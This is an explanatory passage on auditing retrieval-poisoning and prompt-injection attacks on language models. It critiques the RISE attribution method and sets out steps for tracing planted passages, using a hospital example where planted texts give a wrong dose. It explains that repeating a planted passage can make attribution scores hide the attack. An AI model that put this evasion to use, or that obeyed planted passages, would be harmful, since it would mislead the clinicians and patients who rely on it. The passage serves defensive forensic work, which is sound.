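Sengupta and colleagues say RISE can reduce the risk from injected instructions and support auditing under manipulations that resemble prompt injection. In their reported experiments, they repeated, reworded and reordered ordinary text but did not plant any instructions.

They compare scores only when the output stays the same, so their tests also exclude the moment when an attack succeeds and changes the output. They could have started with a prompt that already contained a successful attack and then repeated the planted text, but they report no such test.

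The concern that a high score makes repeated malicious text look legitimate is reasonable if readers treat the score as a sign of trustworthiness. For an investigator, a high score correctly shows that the text influenced the harmful output.

In the hospital example, RISE would give all five planted passages a score of about zero, as it does for any exact copies, and a passage that wasn't planted could get all the credit. Repetition would hide the attack, because a single planted passage would keep a high score. No one appears to have published a test of RISE on planted text, but its scores matched those of leave-one-out in its own removal test, and leave-one-out found only 13% of the planted passages on MuSiQue.

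Scoring the five passages as a group would restore their importance, but the investigator first has to find them all, and they may use different wording. One practical approach is to let another method find the first suspect:

1. Score each passage alone, or use TracLLM or AttnTrace, to find at least one passage that could have caused the output.
2. Search the context and the library for the same claim in other words, and for other texts from the same account.
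3. Remove all the suspects together and run the model several times. If the harmful output persists, search again.
4. Put the suspects back one at a time. If the output returns, that passage is enough to cause it in this context.

A suspect passage that doesn't bring the output back on its own may not contribute to it, or may work only in combination with another, so the investigator should also test combinations before ruling it out. Passages written in good faith can also bring the output back. For example, an outdated guideline could state the same wrong dose as the planted passages, and the hospital would need to correct it without treating its author as an attacker.

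Searching the library matters because the context contains only the passages the software retrieved for one question. If someone planted eight passages and the software retrieved five, deleting only those five could bring the other three into the next doctor's context.
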